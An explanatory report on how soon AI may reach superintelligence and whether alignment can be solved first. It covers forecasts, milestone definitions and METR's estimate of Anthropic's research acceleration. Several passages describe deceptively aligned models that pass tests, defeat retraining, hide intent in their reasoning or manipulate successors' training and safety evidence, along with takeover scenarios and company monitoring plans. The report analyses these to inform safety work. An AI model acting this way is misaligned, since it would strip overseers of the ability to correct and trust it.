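# How close AI is to superintelligence, and whether there is time to make it benevolent

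## What is being timed, and what would make a superintelligence benevolent?

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but some companies are openly trying to build one. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that the company is aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) takes this remark as a starting point for its scenario of the next few years. Researchers disagree about how soon these companies could succeed. They also disagree about alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good, even when nobody can check what it does. There is time to make a superintelligence benevolent only if people learn how to align it before they build it.

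### Why the milestone matters

Most public forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is short of superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, but definitions vary a good deal. OpenAI's charter, quoted alongside rival definitions in *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind set a lower bar for "competent AGI", which has to match the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system as good as an average accountant, translator and programmer could meet DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's.

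Transformative AI is a different kind of milestone because it is defined by its effect on society, which must be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. A very capable system might not qualify for years if firms were slow to adopt it.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people in almost every field, including scientific originality, wisdom and social ability. This definition is close to the one still in use. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not single intellects and do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

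In a 2023 survey of AI academics, forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the median year respondents gave for machines outperforming humans at every possible task was 2047, while the median for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, defines the first milestone as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that met the first definition should come very close to meeting the second. The 69-year gap probably has more to do with what the word "occupation" brings to mind than with the technology, which is why a date for "AGI" is close to useless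 without a definition.

### The ladder from coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members wrote *AI 2027*, has mostly replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones, each with a test. Four of these milestones are relevant here.

An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that codes so well that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AC could take over writing training code, finding bugs and setting up experiments, though people would still decide what was worth trying. It would produce code at least as fast as the engineers did without AI. For modelling purposes, the AI Futures Project also requires the AC to do this with 5 percent of the company's computing power.

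A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also decides which experiments to run. This requires what forecasters call research taste, the skill of setting directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the milestone roughly where a company would choose automated researchers over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. If a laboratory had fifty ideas and enough computing power to test five, a SAR could choose the five, and no person would be needed for that choice or any later step. AI systems would then be doing the research that produces better AI systems, which is called recursive self-improvement.

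Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) extends this beyond AI research and is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's test is whether the system, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States. An employer could give it the work of a tax lawyer, a chip designer or a film editor and get results as good as those of the best people in each field. The test concerns ability, so a system could pass it before anyone had lost a job, and even if there were too few chips to fill every post at once.

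Superintelligence is the top rung. To make "much better" definite, the AI Futures Project requires the gap between the AI and the best human to be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, with ability measured in standard deviations:

s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median professional)]

If the best human in some field is 4 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches on a bell curve, the AI has to be 12 above the median. Fewer than one in 10^32 randomly chosen people would reach that level. Nobody can check whether the bell curve holds that far out, so the figure mainly illustrates how demanding the definition is. The board game Go gives a more concrete example. The program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing of Go to beating any human player in three days, according to *The Problem* (2024) by the Machine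 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods. A superintelligence would have a similar lead over humans in science, business, persuasion and nearly everything else people do by thinking.

These definitions have changed under the same names. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*, also required a SAR to be faster than the best human researcher and cheap enough to run in many copies. Under the current definition, a SAR only has to match the best researchers' output. A SAR forecast from late 2026 therefore refers to a system that is easier to build than the one in a forecast from early 2025.

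### Obedience, takeover and benevolence

"Aligned" is at least as ambiguous as "AGI". Jha and colleagues point out that alignment is a relation, so anyone using the word must specify what is being aligned and to what. They find three answers in the research literature, which correspond roughly to three conditions that people often treat as one.

One meaning of alignment is doing what the developer says. Jha and colleagues call this task reliability. On this view, any output that falls short of what the developers wanted is a failure of alignment, whether the cause is disobedience or incompetence. Much everyday work on chatbots, such as training them to follow instructions or to make things up less often, is alignment in this sense.

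Avoiding a takeover is a separate problem. The worry is that training leaves a very capable system with an objective its developers did not intend, and that the system pursues it competently. Such a system would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer correct it, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. Some prominent researchers dismiss this scenario; Yann LeCun has called it "ridiculously overblown". Jha and colleagues observe that hardly anyone wants an AI takeover, so the dispute is mostly about what is likely to happen, not about values.

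The remaining condition is that the system is good for people. The nearest concept in the literature is Jha and colleagues' "social judiciousness". By this standard, a system is misaligned if, in the setting where people use it, it creates or worsens undesirable trends in society. Their example is a recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers asked, and leaves its users addicted or polarised. Benevolence requires somewhat more than the absence of such harm, since what the system does must actually be good for people.

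A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. The recommender, for example, obeys but does harm. A superintelligence that carried out a dictator's orders would be obedient and would not have taken over anything itself, but nobody living under the dictator would call it benevolent. If it refused those orders, it would be disobedient but, in that instance, good. A deceptively aligned system would look obedient in every test and then later disobey.

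So a benevolent superintelligence has to meet the third condition by definition. In practice it also has to avoid a takeover, because even if a machine seized control and governed kindly, people could not remove it if it stopped governing kindly or if they had misjudged it from the start. Obedience is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. It is still very useful while nobody can verify a system's values, because a system with poor judgement may refuse the wrong orders, and people can switch off and retrain an obedient one.

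Progress on one condition can also set back another. Jha and colleagues use the example of hallucination, where a model confidently states falsehoods. Reducing hallucination makes the model more useful and limits misinformation, but it may also make the model more aware of its own situation, which helps a system that has something to hide. Training a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable carries a similar risk, because the model may learn to conceal its intent without changing its behaviour. A claim that "alignment is improving" therefore needs to specify the sense of alignment it refers to, much as a claim about AGI needs to specify what it means by AGI.

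### Comparing two uncertain dates

There is enough time if A, the date by which alignment is good enough for superintelligence, comes before S, the date superintelligence arrives. The deadline may fall before S if people lose the ability to change the outcome earlier. Neither date is known, so forecasters should estimate each as a probability distribution over many years.

Forecasters usually summarize a distribution by its median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median can differ from the single most likely year. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it. Many readers took the title as a flat prediction, and the team later added a note to correct them.

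A median also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave these dates for the Automated Coder. The forecasters have since moved to earlier dates, but the spread shows how unsure they were.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
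| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three were within five months of each other on how soon an AC could arrive but forty years apart on how late it could be, and the medians alone don't show either fact.

Some medians also assume that AGI will arrive this century. In June 2026, the superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* put the probability of AGI this century at 80 percent and, if it does arrive by then, the median year at 2047. A single forecaster who held both views would give AGI only a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2047, so their overall median would be some years later.

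Whether alignment (A) comes before superintelligence (S) depends as much on how strongly the two dates are linked as on either median. In an invented example, A has a median of 2035 and S a median of 2040, and both are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, superintelligence has about a 24 percent chance of arriving first. If they tend to move together, with a correlation of 0.8, that chance drops to about 6 percent. They might well move together, since AI that speeds up capabilities research could speed up alignment research too.

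The date A is also harder to pin down. A company can test whether it still needs its engineers by working without them, but a similar trial would not show whether a system is safe to trust with everything, because a deceptively aligned system would pass.

Most of the forecasts in this field assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* settled on dates conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, on the grounds that this is more informative than guessing how much governments might intervene. It is also more practical, because people consult these forecasts partly to decide whether to slow down, and a forecast that already factored in their decision would be of little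 help. The published dates are therefore earlier than the same forecasters would expect if they thought a pause likely.

### Early versions of the question

In 1951 Alan Turing spoke of thinking machines that would "outstrip our feeble powers" and take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, the intelligence explosion, which MIRI describes as a feedback loop in which an AI's improvements to itself make it better at improving itself. If Good was right, superintelligence could come soon after human-level AI, so a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive is nearly a forecast of when superintelligence will.

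Forecasters began giving dates later, and at first they based them on hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil settled on 2029 that same year. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

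Bostrom was among the first to consider both the timing of superintelligence and its control. In a mailing-list message of October 1997, Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, described plans for a paper that would explain why superintelligence might arrive within 30 or 40 years or sooner, and then ask whether anyone would be able to control it. The paper estimated the brain's computing power at roughly 10^17 operations per second, based on 10^11 neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, signalling some 100 times a second at 5 bits a signal. Moravec's work on the retina suggested that 10^14 might be enough. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 1.5 × 10^12. If computing power kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. For the software, Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that neuroscience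 would need fifteen years to work out the brain's basic principles. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, because AIs would help to build better AIs and could copy skills directly from one another. These estimates made a case for superintelligence by 2033, though in a 2008 postscript Bostrom put the probability below 50 percent.

Bostrom's paper covers control much more briefly. He called it contentious whether programmers could guarantee "perpetual obedience and subservience, or at least non-harmfulness", and did not estimate how long it might take to find out. He predicted that people would probably build superintelligence even without such a guarantee.

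## At what point do the alignment problems become urgent?

People may lose the ability to correct AI systems before a superintelligence exists, so the deadline for alignment could fall months or years before the dates most forecasts give. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists several dates that people confuse when they discuss how much time is left, including when AI takes over AI research, when human decisions stop making a difference, and when AIs are visibly in charge.

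### The candidate deadlines

The alignment problems might first become urgent when AI systems take over AI research. While people do the research, they can inspect each step. Once AI systems write the training code, choose the data and grade the results, a flaw in their aims can pass to their successors. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, warns that models in heavy use inside an AI company could manipulate how it trains the next models and the evidence it uses to judge whether those models are safe.

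AI laboratories have begun gradually handing over their research to AI models. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that the leading American laboratories would automate more and more of their research and engineering during the year. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model whose training was supervised to a significant degree by other models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

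This deadline is early, but the standard to meet by then is lower than the one for superintelligence. The AI systems doing research have to be trustworthy enough to work honestly on alignment, and they can then help with the harder problems. If they are not, systems that nobody should rely on will do the rest of the alignment work.

Another candidate is the training of the first system that could resist correction. Developers usually fix a misbehaving model by retraining it, which works only if they notice the fault and the model can't prevent the repair. A deceptively aligned system could make retraining fail. The deadline is the training run rather than the release, because training gives the system its aims. This could come before the handover, since a model might become good at deception before it became good at research. Anthropic recommends that, once such sabotage is plausible, developers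 argue that their models will not carry it out. At first they can argue that a model is incapable of sabotage, but later they also need evidence about its inclinations, which is harder to get.

After the point of no return, human decisions can no longer change the outcome. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this is the date to plan around, and gave three examples of how it could precede any takeover:

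- A developer has a superhuman AI that it has not released and cannot align. Rivals will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The AIs might need years to take control, but nobody could stop them.
- Fairly weak AIs are spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing down is politically impossible, while capabilities improve much faster than alignment.
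- AI is good at persuasion and not much else, but it has damaged public debate so badly that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously.

In the persuasion example, the point of no return comes before the handover of research. Kokotajlo's argument also affects when long-term research has to start. If a programme needs five years to produce results and the point of no return comes two years before superintelligence, the programme has to start seven years before superintelligence.

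The idea of a single point of no return may be misleading. Kokotajlo accepts that people could lose influence gradually, and that the loss may have begun years ago. In that case there is no last day for action, and each year of delay leaves people with less influence. Mowshowitz expects a gradual loss but still finds the concept useful. That seems right for planning, since someone choosing between a two-year and a ten-year project needs only a rough date. In November 2026, Mowshowitz thought humanity was unlikely to pass the point of no return during 2027, but considered it a realistic possibility.

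The last of these events, visible loss of control, is the easiest to recognise but the least useful as a deadline, because by then it is too late to act. But people could learn from a small incident that they were still able to contain.

### Arguments for starting early

The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the arrival of advanced AI to that of an alien civilisation to argue that several decades' notice is not a good reason to do nothing. In a 2014 article for The Independent that he wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, the aliens say they will arrive in a few decades, and humanity tells them to call when they get here. In Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the aliens give 30 to 50 years' notice and receive an out-of-office reply.

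The comparison assumes that the arrival is certain, which was easier to dispute in 2014 than it is now. It also ignores that people are building AI and so have some control over when it arrives. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show which preparations would help, but it does show that "it's decades away" is not an adequate answer. In *Stuart Russell*, Henshall's 2023 TIME profile, Russell said it now seemed much more likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. He was encouraged, though, by the response to an open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a pause on giant AI experiments.

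Others accept that AI could be dangerous but would rather wait for a clear sign that it is close. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no such sign will come. The essay draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students reacted 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to people looking to one another to see whether alarm is appropriate. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets everyone know at the same moment that they can leave without looking foolish. He expects the signs of AGI to be like the smoke, in that people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

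Even the experts closest to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the Wright brothers flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of prominent AI researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered, and one said that AI would not reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then 50 to 60 percent. Within months a new paper reported up to 70 percent.

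Wright and Fermi are hand-picked cases, and experts also predict technologies too early, as Moravec did in expecting human-level AI by 2010. The history supports wide uncertainty about dates more than it supports early dates. But wide uncertainty is enough for Yudkowsky's argument, because waiting for a clear warning is unsafe if we can't rule out a near date.

The social half of the argument has held up less well. Yudkowsky wrote that there would never be a time before the end when people could talk about imminent AGI without fear of looking foolish. OpenAI has now publicly announced an "AGI era", and people routinely discuss near dates for AGI. Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before the end, which makes his prediction hard to refute. An alarm was mainly supposed to create agreement that it is time to act, and there is still no such agreement.

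Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, set out which kinds of work should come first. His main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. A distant threat is hard to make out, so early researchers may study the wrong risk, or do slowly what later tools would make easy. Ord thought this could cut the value of specific research to less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. But work that changes a field's direction, builds lasting skills or recruits more people brings benefits for longer if it starts sooner. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before, so adding people at the end doesn't help much. Ord concluded that the following decade should go mostly to building up people, money and influence, with most technical research left until later. He made exceptions for early research that would show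 whether the risk was real or attract other researchers.

That advice assumed there were 25 to 35 years to go, based on a survey of experts. For anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years, Ord's argument now favours direct technical work. If a movement grows by 20 percent a year, one recruit becomes about 240 people in thirty years, but fewer than two in three years. Nearsightedness also matters less when the systems that worry people are close. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord maintains that nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, and recommends a portfolio of work that accounts for that uncertainty.

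### The case for waiting

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known argument against early work. In a 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars, which could be a serious problem one day but which nobody can usefully work on now. He said evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work on it productively. Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to be on one.

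Recent progress has largely undermined Ng's estimate of the distance. Even the superforecasters surveyed in June 2026, who are cautious by the standards of the field, think AGI will probably arrive this century. The claim that nobody could do useful work on alignment was more reasonable in 2015, although by 2017 Yudkowsky could point to several published research agendas. It no longer holds, because researchers can now test capable models for deception, try to correct it and observe the results.

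A more general objection is that work on unknown systems is likely to be wasted. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety laws passed now would be premature and aim at the wrong targets, according to a review of their work in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship. The objection gets some support from Yudkowsky's own estimate that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. If tools improve that fast, alignment research gets easier too, and some of it is better left until later. The objection is now weak for research on existing models, but it is stronger for research on superintelligence itself, because nobody has one to experiment on and methods that work on today's models may not carry over.

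Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor are calm is that they regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity, whose effects will be large but slow. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that developers first have to turn a new capability into a product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. On this view, risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to intervene, and a sudden advance in capability is no reason to panic. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that recursive self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI and a better design can't remove them.

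The economic part of this view has held up. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson observed that employment and wages were still rising in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation, such as radiology. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also expects adoption to be hard. In *My AI Opinions*, he thinks it as likely as not that at least ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them.

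Another of their claims, that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, has held up less well. AI models now help to supervise the training of other models. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan themselves pointed, in *AI as Normal Technology*, to growing evidence that AI agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help.

Slow adoption also gives little protection against the earliest deadlines. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their argument about adoption applies to jobs and not to misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. Neither does an AI company automating its own research, because it already has the model and the staff to use it, and it needs no customers. It could finish handing its research over to AI while most hospitals and law firms were still working out how to use chatbots.

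Kapoor and Narayanan separately argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so isn't especially hard. If that is true of AI systems that do AI research, alignment is much less urgent. It is harder to believe if those systems also produce the evidence that the controls are working. Meanwhile, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest heavily in resilience, meaning defences spread across society, to avoid being forced into emergency restrictions later.

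### What people can leave to an aligned superintelligence

If alignment succeeds, a superintelligence could presumably help with every other problem, which suggests working on alignment now and postponing the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept this argument for some problems. They see limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. They would also mostly postpone work on nanotechnology and on technologies that reshape people's preferences, which they expect to arrive late.

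MacAskill and Moorhouse would not postpone work on problems that arise before a superintelligence can help. Their main example is a seizure of power. A group that controlled an AI company or a government could use AI of intermediate ability to make its position permanent, and a later superintelligence would then belong to that group. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to come earlier than that of AI takeover, because AIs can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some.

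Other problems arise late but can be solved only early. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, even with good advice. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of everything, so each could agree in advance to share. A country that already has a superintelligence has no reason to make that deal.

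Early work can also affect what help AI gives and how soon people can use it. Developers are already deciding whether AI advisers will flatter or challenge their users, and whether these advisers will help a politician pursue narrow self-interest. Governments can remove rules that would prevent officials from using good AI advice in a crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse think getting such help even a few months earlier could matter a great deal when events are moving quickly.

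Developers can't leave alignment to an aligned superintelligence, because they would have to solve alignment before they could build one. They can only delegate parts of the work to weaker AI systems, which again raises the question of whether those systems are trustworthy when they take it over.

### The thresholds companies have set

Because there is no agreed alarm, AI companies have set thresholds of their own. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated AI research is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress has become twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. If a normal year brings improvements equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, a year at double speed would bring improvements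 equivalent to 81 times as much.

For models at this level, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans systematic alignment assessments, ambitious security projects and a published risk report with outside review. The threshold doesn't require a pause, though Anthropic could choose one. Anthropic recommends that every developer at this level make a strong case that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It won't commit to following all of its industry-wide recommendations alone, because it thinks less careful companies would then set the pace of AI development.

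In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Newer models have moved closer to the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August report, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that an unreleased model scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview.

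The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one capability level for models that substantially accelerate AI progress and another for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost. At both levels, the framework called for stronger security to prevent theft of the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement partly because it could make AI harder for people to control. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level, which requires tighter security, if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. A model reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its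 first model to reach Critical in a different category, cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026). It still released the model, limiting the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, so reaching a threshold does not necessarily give researchers more time to work on alignment.

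## How close is AI to doing its own research?

AI systems now do much of the work of AI research at the leading companies, but people still make most of the decisions about what to try and what the results mean. The most detailed outside evidence on how much this speeds up progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. The report estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than it used to.

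### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The data included scores for unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR dated these models from the day most employees could use them. METR neither requested nor received access to them.

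Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as making a program pass a set of tests. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup was close to 1.3 times or 3 times.

Measuring a pace over several years requires a scale that covers every model of the period, and no single benchmark does. A very bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0 percent on a hard test, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out, and a good model and an excellent one both score 100 percent on an easy test. Models pass through the informative middle quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) solved this by fitting many benchmarks at once. Each model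 m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α:

predicted score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

A model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Suppose an old model scores 40 percent on an easy benchmark, and a newer model scores 90 percent on the same benchmark but 15 percent on a hard one. The newest model scores 60 percent on the hard one. The oldest and newest models have no benchmark in common, but they can be placed on the same scale because each shares one with the middle model.

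Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, to compare the company's progress before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
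|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A rate of 1.1 times the old one would be only a slight acceleration, so the index alone doesn't establish that progress has doubled.

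METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend is more reliable.

A single jump adds to progress once, whereas a steeper slope keeps adding to it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic's progress only jumped when it introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The public models alone could be explained that way. A jump combined with a steeper slope is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope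 1.63 times as steep also matched the data well.

Any claim that progress is "twice as fast" has another problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that a thermometer does. Progress in ability has sped up less than progress on the index if ten points at the top represent a smaller real improvement than ten points lower down, and more if they represent a larger one.

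### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues combine METR's two estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. They and others base forecasts on this figure, which depends on a judgement METR calls substantially uncertain.

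The public evidence for the 80 percent figure is thin. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

nostalgebraist (2024) offers a rival explanation in a later comment on METR's findings, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. The best models' rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled that year, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful answers. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, perhaps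 because Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but it conflicts with METR's claim about the present, and outsiders can't settle the disagreement with the published data. Later data could help distinguish the two explanations, because a change in training method could produce one lasting increase in pace, while AI that keeps getting better at research should make the pace rise again.

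If METR is right about AI's share, AI must be helping researchers far more than "doubling" suggests. Ajeya Cotra goes through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Progress in capabilities comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms in turn takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where these matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour:

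required increase in labour = (increase in algorithmic progress)²

A speed-up of two to three times needs four to nine times as much effective labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, which is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work every day.

Anthropic's staff reported something similar in informal Slack polls that October, estimating on average that the company's best internal model sped up their work about twelvefold. METR treats this as very loose evidence, since employees voted with emoji reactions. In an earlier survey on AI tools by METR (2026), participants reported a median gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and 3 times in speed. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value, because people may use the time saved for less important work.

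In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, but others at METR disagree.

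In Cotra's model, a tenfold gain in researchers' labour speeds up progress much more than a twofold gain. Doubling their labour would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. METR's conclusion therefore depends on the higher reports of uplift being roughly right, or on experiments relying less on scarce compute than Cotra assumes.

### What Anthropic redacted

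Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

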